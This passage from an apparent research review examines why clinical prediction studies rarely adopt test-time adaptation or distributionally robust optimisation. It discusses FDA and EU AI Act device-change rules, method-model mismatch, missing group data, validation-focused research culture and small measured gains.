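| Device rules | Yes | No | Yes, but less |
| Kind of model | Most versions | For trees, until recently | No |
| Missing information | Yes | Yes | Only if outcomes are missing |
| Studies that end at validation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliarity or lack of tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small or uncertain gains | Yes | Yes | No |

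### US rules on changing a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that makes a significant change usually has to apply again. In 2019 FDA proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application and can make them without applying again once FDA has authorised the plan.

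FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which FDA's current version, from August 2025, keeps:

1. A description of the changes, which should be few, specific and testable.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the new version.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

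This guidance is not binding and does not rule out TTA. In the 2024 version, FDA says it will consider plans for changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ between hospitals, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such changes can go.

The testing recommendations are harder for TTA to meet. FDA recommends linking every change to a specific test with pass criteria set in advance. Manufacturers should use test data that represent the intended patients and are kept separate from the training data. They should not release a change that fails its test unless they can resolve the failure.

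Tent changes the model after every batch. Software could retest the model on stored labelled cases after each change, but those cases would come from earlier patients, so the results would show whether the model had become worse for them but not whether it had improved for new patients.

Testing a model on the new patients requires their outcomes. Suppose a sepsis model catches about 80% of cases, and a hospital wants to measure this figure to within five percentage points. The hospital would need about 246 sepsis cases. If 12% of patients develop sepsis, that means about 2,050 patients, or more than three months of admissions at 20 a day. By then the hospital could use the same outcomes to recalibrate the model, so test-time adaptation would have lost its main advantage, which is that it works without outcomes.

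Adapting the model once would fit the guidance better than adapting it continuously. The FDA's examples of suitable changes include support for new makes of imaging equipment and new ways of normalising the inputs. A plan might allow a manufacturer to recompute normalisation statistics when a hospital installs a new scanner, test the adapted model on labelled images from that scanner, and then freeze it.

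Methods that restore the original model after each patient might also be easier to authorise. Each prediction is independent of earlier patients, so a manufacturer could test the whole procedure much as it would test a fixed model. This is an inference, as the guidance does not discuss such methods. If device rules were the main obstacle, these methods should be the most common form of TTA in clinical use, but the reviews of deployed models report none.

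Around the time of the December 2024 guidance, an FDA official said that the agency had not authorised any adaptive devices, according to Healthcare Dive. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after its release, reports more than 1,500 authorised AI devices by June 2026 and describes marketed devices as generally locked.

Manufacturers seldom seek permission even for ordinary updates. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered fewer devices and found plans for 28 of 168 from 2024 (16.7%). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified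 barriers remain, because manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans.

The retraining of Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs, did go through such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set. Its developers also checked that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. The process works well for occasional updates that use labelled data, like this one.

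### EU rules on substantial modification

The AI Act adds a second layer of rules to the EU's medical device law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. The provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after any substantial modification.

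Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. Recital 128 defines this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, which seems to include TTA.

Neither provision makes clear how much the provider must determine in advance. A provider can specify exactly how Tent calculates its updates, but cannot know which parameter values Tent will reach at each hospital. TTA could therefore qualify for the exception if describing the procedure is enough, but not if the provider has to describe the resulting model.

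Medical device law has its own test for changes, and the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group addressed its overlap with the AI Act in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, changes that the provider determined in advance and the first assessment covered should not count as changes to the certified device either. The manufacturer has to apply both tests to any other change because, as OpenRegulatory explains, a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under device law.

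In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes prioritising emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates generally come under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer might avoid adding TTA to an older device because doing so could bring the whole device under the requirements.

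### What device rules can explain

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems came too late to have directly caused the low use of TTA found in reviews of studies from 2024 or earlier. The Act also exempts most research. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept the second exemption. Very few of the models in the review by Otokiti and colleagues were in production, so rules on marketed devices would not have applied directly to most of them.

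US device rules may not apply to many clinical risk scores either. The FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. A logistic regression with a dozen visible inputs could plausibly qualify for this relaxed oversight.

The rules could still have an indirect effect if researchers who hope to sell a model avoid methods that would be hard to authorise. In that case, they would probably prefer DRO to TTA. FDA's guidance on change control plans even lists resilience to changing clinical conditions among the aims of training and testing. DRO still appears to be rare, although reviewers could easily have missed it.

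There is therefore good documentary evidence that device rules make continuous TTA difficult in marketed products. The claim that these rules also influence academic studies is an inference, and the rules cannot explain why studies rarely use DRO.

### Models the methods were not built for

Most adaptation methods were designed for neural networks, while most of the deployed clinical models in the reviews are regressions or other simpler types. Logistic regression has no normalisation layers, but a developer could still apply Tent's objective, minimising prediction entropy, to the slope b and intercept a of logistic recalibration, which are the nearest equivalents of Tent's scales and offsets. Recalibration fits a and b to observed outcomes, whereas entropy minimisation does not use outcomes and can always lower the entropy further by raising b.

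In the hypothetical sepsis hospital, 200 patients have a 40% risk and 800 have a 5% risk. Doubling everyone's log-odds (b = 2) changes these predictions to 31% and 0.3%. This reduces the average entropy, which Tent minimises, from 0.29 to 0.14, but it also reduces the expected number of sepsis cases from 120 to 64, even though the patients are the same. Tent can therefore run on a logistic regression, but it adjusts the same two numbers as recalibration and chooses them by entropy, which is a worse guide to their correct values.

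Tree ensembles have no useful gradient for Tent to follow. A tree might send patients with lactate above 2.0 down one branch and everyone else down another, and moving that threshold very slightly usually changes no one's prediction. Methods based on class prototypes, such as T3A, need the internal features of a neural network, which trees also lack.

Some corrections that need no labels work with any model because they change only its inputs or outputs. If a new analyser reads lactate 10% too high, a hospital can divide every reading by 1.1 before it reaches the trees, provided the patients have not changed. The prevalence corrections for label shift need only a model's predictions, and the EM version has been available since 2002. None of the 15 studies in the 2021 review by Guo and colleagues appears to have used a prevalence correction. Incompatibility cannot explain this, since 13 of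 them used logistic regression.

It does not explain the low use of DRO with logistic regression either. The loss is convex, so the standard algorithm for group DRO is guaranteed to converge, and a small regression cannot memorise rare groups as a large network can. General DRO software for trees appeared only in 2025, but ordinary software for boosted trees accepts a weight for each record, so developers could already give more weight to groups with high losses and retrain.

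Researchers have started to design TTA for tables, as in *Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Tabular Data*, but the easiest targets are still image models. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, describe a network that outlines the layers of the retina in eye scans but made errors on scans from an older device. They used the original network to label those scans, then trained a new version on these pseudo-labels while heavily altering the images. In the example they show, the new version outlined the layers accurately. This is not strictly TTA, because the retraining happened before use, but it shows applied researchers using unlabelled data when they had a suitable model and an obvious change of equipment.

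The mismatch between methods and models is therefore a well-supported explanation for why methods like Tent are absent. It is a much weaker explanation for the absence of DRO and of corrections that leave the model unchanged.

### Missing groups and settings

Group DRO requires a group label for each training record. Published evaluations of medical AI often omit even basic demographic information. Ong and colleagues cite a review of approved AI tools for eye images in which only 52% of the evaluation studies reported patients' ages, 51% their sex and 21% their ethnicity. Among the 168 US devices from 2024, 43.5% of the public summaries gave data on sex and 15.5% on race or ethnicity.

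These figures measure what developers published, and developers may hold more data than they report. Hospital records normally include age and sex, so missing labels would seldom prevent developers from using group DRO with groups defined by those attributes. But the groups that matter for deployment shift can be much harder to identify.

Few developers would think to define groups by file format, but a change of format can cause errors. Ong and colleagues exported the same eye scan in three formats. The pixels differed slightly, and a model trained on one format made errors on the other two, breaking the retina into disconnected pieces in one of them. Even developers who thought to group scans by format might struggle to get the information, because manufacturers store scans in proprietary files that researchers often have to reverse-engineer to extract basic details.

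Small groups cause another problem because their losses are hard to measure. Suppose 1,000 patients at the sepsis hospital fall into ten groups of 100 with the same mix of risks, and the model predicts every patient's risk correctly. Each group has a true log loss of 0.29, but by chance the group with the highest measured loss will typically have one of about 0.39. Group DRO would then give that group more weight even though the model predicts equally well for all ten. Developers can limit this problem by using fewer, larger groups, but a large group's average loss may hide poor predictions for some of its patients.

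A single hospital also lacks data from several sites, which domain generalisation methods usually train on. It can instead use time periods as groups, as Guo and colleagues did with their Boston records, but past periods may not include the kind of change that comes next.

Other kinds of DRO need a radius instead of groups, and source data alone cannot determine it. A team used to choosing penalties by cross-validation may find its choice of radius hard to defend to reviewers. Ordinary training is equivalent to using a radius of zero, so it also makes an untested assumption about shift. Reviewers may rarely question that assumption because it is the default, though this is speculation.

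Missing information is a real limitation, and the figures on demographic reporting support this, but it is an inference that it has stopped many teams from using DRO. If it were the main obstacle, methods that need less information should be more common. CVaR needs no group labels, yet there is no sign that applied studies use it more often than group DRO.

### Studies that end at validation

Most clinical prediction studies build a model, test it on existing records and stop there. According to Ong and colleagues, academic papers on medical AI have mostly developed or validated new models under tightly controlled conditions, and far fewer have dealt with retraining across settings and over time. They suggest researchers may expect new models to attract grants and prominent publications more easily than maintenance does. They offer this as opinion, without survey data.

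Counts from *Maturity Framework for Operationalizing Machine Learning Applications in Health Care* (2025) support the first part of this account. The paper reviewed studies of machine learning operations, the engineering practices for deploying models and keeping them working. Its main search returned 2,712 studies, but it included only 19, even though proofs of concept were eligible. Fourteen of the 19 had continuous monitoring and 13 had continual learning.

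In that review, continual learning meant retraining a model on new data once its performance fell to a set level. A hospital normally needs outcome data to detect such a fall, so teams that build a maintenance system are likely to start with updates that use labelled data. Ong and colleagues add that finance and retail companies routinely update their models but tend to keep their methods private, which leaves medical researchers with few examples to copy.

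Reporting standards don't push researchers towards TTA or DRO, and neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI requires either method. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, has items on differences between the development and evaluation data and on any updating, such as recalibration, but a study can satisfy them without updating anything. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps reviewers judge a model's quality, risk of bias and relevance to their own setting.

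Unlike most of the other explanations, this one accounts for the rarity of both TTA and labelled updates. It fits DRO less well, because DRO takes place during development, the stage that researchers do publish, and a study that tests a model at another hospital would be a natural place to try it. Researchers can also simulate TTA without a deployment by running the model on later patients in order, as Lu and Nemati did for ventilation.

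Researchers probably get much more credit for inventing a method than for applying an existing one to a clinical problem. That would explain why hundreds of papers propose adaptation methods while few applied studies use them, even though a preference for novelty might be expected to favour the two methods over recalibration, which is older.

### Familiarity and software

Applied researchers may not know about these methods. A survey could test this directly, but without one, any evidence is indirect.

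Clinical researchers write about updating, recalibration and transportability, while machine-learning researchers write about adaptation and robustness. These different terms make the methods hard for reviewers to count, and a clinical team looking for ways to handle shift could miss relevant papers for the same reason.

Unfamiliarity could also explain why Tranchellini and colleagues included neither method in their sepsis comparison. But they may have known about both and left them out, since no comparison can include every method.

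A simpler explanation for some of the older findings is that the studies were published before Tent or soon after it. But this cannot explain why the prevalence correction, which dates from 2002, is also rarely used.

Software has been a more definite limitation, both for DRO with trees and for TTA, where most code comes from research on images. Published medical code is often no easier to build on. Ong and colleagues cite studies which found that few radiology papers shared their code, and that those that did often documented it poorly. If a lack of tools has held DRO back, its use with trees should rise in studies that began after the 2025 library appeared. Those studies are too recent for existing reviews to have counted.

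### Whether abstention is reasonable

Researchers might also know about the methods and have good reasons not to use them. On patient records, the gains over ordinary training have usually been small or uncertain, and Tent made predictions worse in its most direct test. Test-time adaptation also needs settings that are hard to choose without labels. If a hospital recalibrates its model instead, its staff can understand and check the correction.

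Most teams have too little test data to tell whether a small gain is real. AdaTTT, for example, improved AUROC by 0.010 at its main hospital. A team would need roughly 1,000 positive cases for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, even if it compared two models on the same patients and their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.9. If 5% of patients have the outcome, that means about 20,000 patients in the test data alone.

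However, a good reason not to use these methods may not be why developers didn't use them. The largest comparisons of DRO on patient records appeared in 2021 and 2022, and the most direct test of TTA in 2025, so developers who built their models earlier could not have relied on those results. The reviews don't describe teams that considered either method and rejected it.

The neglect of recalibration also counts against this explanation. Recalibration takes little effort, is well understood and often corrects large errors, yet developers seldom apply it, even to deployed models. If such a useful method is rarely used, the rarity of TTA and DRO is weak evidence of how well they work. Many teams may never have got as far as choosing between them.

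Few studies have tested current versions of these methods on patient records. Many published comparisons used early methods designed for images, and the main tests of DRO used neural networks instead of tree-based models. The AdaTTT results came from three sites and one clinical outcome. Larger gains are therefore possible, but the limited testing is not evidence that they exist.

The case for avoiding these methods is also stronger in patient care than in research. Letting an untested method change a hospital's sepsis alerts puts patients at risk, whereas adding group DRO to a comparison on old records does not, and it needs little extra training time. Small expected gains are a good reason not to rely on the methods, but they do not explain why so few applied studies include them even as a comparison.
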